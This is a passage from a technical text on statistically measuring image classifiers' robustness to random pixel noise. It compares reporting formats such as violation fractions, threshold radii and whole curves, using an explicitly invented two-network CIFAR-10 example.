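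The guarantee for the radially uniform fraction, in the second row, does not cover ordinary pixel noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each value has a typical L2 length of σ√d, which is about 55σ on CIFAR-10, and lengths near 10σ are far less likely. Reporting χ as a worst case assumes that the size of the noise varies widely, as it might if a camera's sensor noise depended on the light.

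Noise that is reset to the limits when it goes out of range no longer belongs to the class in the third row, because its density has a spike at each limit. This probably explains why Gaussian noise caused more errors than uniform noise in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Correlated noise is outside all three classes. If every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same random amount, a classifier whose boundary depends on total brightness fails 47.5% of the time at 20ε*, compared with 8 × 10^-7 for independent uniform noise. An attacker's perturbations are also outside the three classes, because an attacker can choose a vertex directly.

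Bai and colleagues object that safe regions are generally not convex and symmetric, and offer two other arguments for the uniform distribution. The first is that an analyst who knows only the volume of the violating set can determine the violation probability only if the distribution is uniform. Under any other distribution, the same volume is compatible with both higher and lower probabilities. This argument is almost circular, and Bai and colleagues remark that the worst-case distribution in this sense is whichever one defines volume. The second is that uniform sampling needs the fewest samples when searching for the worst value of a function that cannot change abruptly, although the number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

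### The whole curve

Webb and colleagues plotted the fraction against the radius on a logarithmic scale, which avoids choosing a single radius or threshold. From the curve, a reader can find the radius at any measured fraction, the highest fraction up to a given radius, and, by averaging, the radially uniform fraction. A reader can't reconstruct the curve from any one of these numbers.

A curve of violation fraction against radius needs the same information as a single fraction, including the norm and the unit of the radius. The clipping rule can affect the fraction more than the network does. For the black MNIST image in the section on flat boundaries, changing the clipping rule changed the fraction by almost four orders of magnitude while the boundary stayed the same.

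The sample size determines the smallest fraction a curve can show. If N samples at some radius contain no violation, the plot should show an upper limit of about 3/N there, because zero cannot appear on a logarithmic scale and omitting the point would hide that the radius was tested. Plotting one curve per image, or curves for the median and some percentiles, shows how much images vary, which a single average curve hides.

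Plotting the normal score z multiplied by the radius makes a departure from flatness easier to spot. This product is constant for a flat boundary with many comparable weights, rises with the radius if the boundary bends away from the image, and falls if it bends towards it.

Plotting violation fractions against the typical noise length instead of ε extends the matching rule from the previous section to whole L∞ and L2 curves. The rule still fails for boundaries that depend on only a few input values, and no single rescaling of the axis fixes this for all networks.

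### One set of measurements in each format

In this invented example, an analyst tests two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image, drawing 1 million uniform samples from the full L∞ box, without clipping, at each of six radii. Network A has a flat boundary with z = 24/ε, where ε is in grey levels. Network B's boundary is nearer but bends away from the image, so z = 16/ε + 0.12ε.

| Radius | φ for A | φ for B |
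|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | none found (below 0.0003%) | 0.0004% |
| 6/255 | 0.003% | 0.035% |
| 8/255 | 0.135% | 0.154% |
| 10/255 | 0.82% | 0.26% |
| 12/255 | 2.3% | 0.28% |
| 16/255 | 6.7% | 0.18% |

The next table reports these results in each of the formats above, with values between the measured radii taken from the two formulas.

| Format | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ at 8/255 | 0.135% | 0.154% | A, barely |
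| Radius at 0.01% | 6.5/255 | 5.2/255 | A |
| Radius at 1% | 10.3/255 | never reached | B |
| 3,072nd root of φ at 8/255 | 99.785% | 99.789% | A, barely |
| χ up to 8/255 | 0.011% | 0.025% | A |
| χ up to 16/255 | 1.3% | 0.13% | B |
| Highest φ up to 16/255 | 6.7% | 0.28% | B |

The networks look almost identical at the usual radius of 8/255 only because their curves cross nearby. At 6/255, B fails 11 times as often as A, and at 12/255, A fails 8 times as often as B. Reporting the radius at which the fraction reaches a threshold gives a clear winner at either threshold, but the winner depends on which threshold is used. B has no such radius for a 1% threshold because its fraction never gets that high, and an analyst might mistake this for a failed search.

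The roots for A and B are nearly equal at every radius. Even at 16/255, where the fractions differ by a factor of 38, the roots are 99.91% for A and 99.79% for B.

At 8/255, the ordinary fraction is nearly the same for both networks, but the radially uniform fraction distinguishes them because B starts to fail at smaller radii. Extending the range to 16/255 reverses the order, so the upper limit of the range matters as much as ε does for the ordinary fraction. The highest fraction corrects the impression that B improves between 12/255 and 16/255, but it doesn't show which network fails first.

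Multiplying z by the radius shows why the curves cross. For A, the product is 24 at every radius where the samples contain violations. For B, it rises from 18 at 4/255 to 24 at 8/255 and 47 at 16/255, as expected for a boundary that starts closer to the image than A's and bends away from it.
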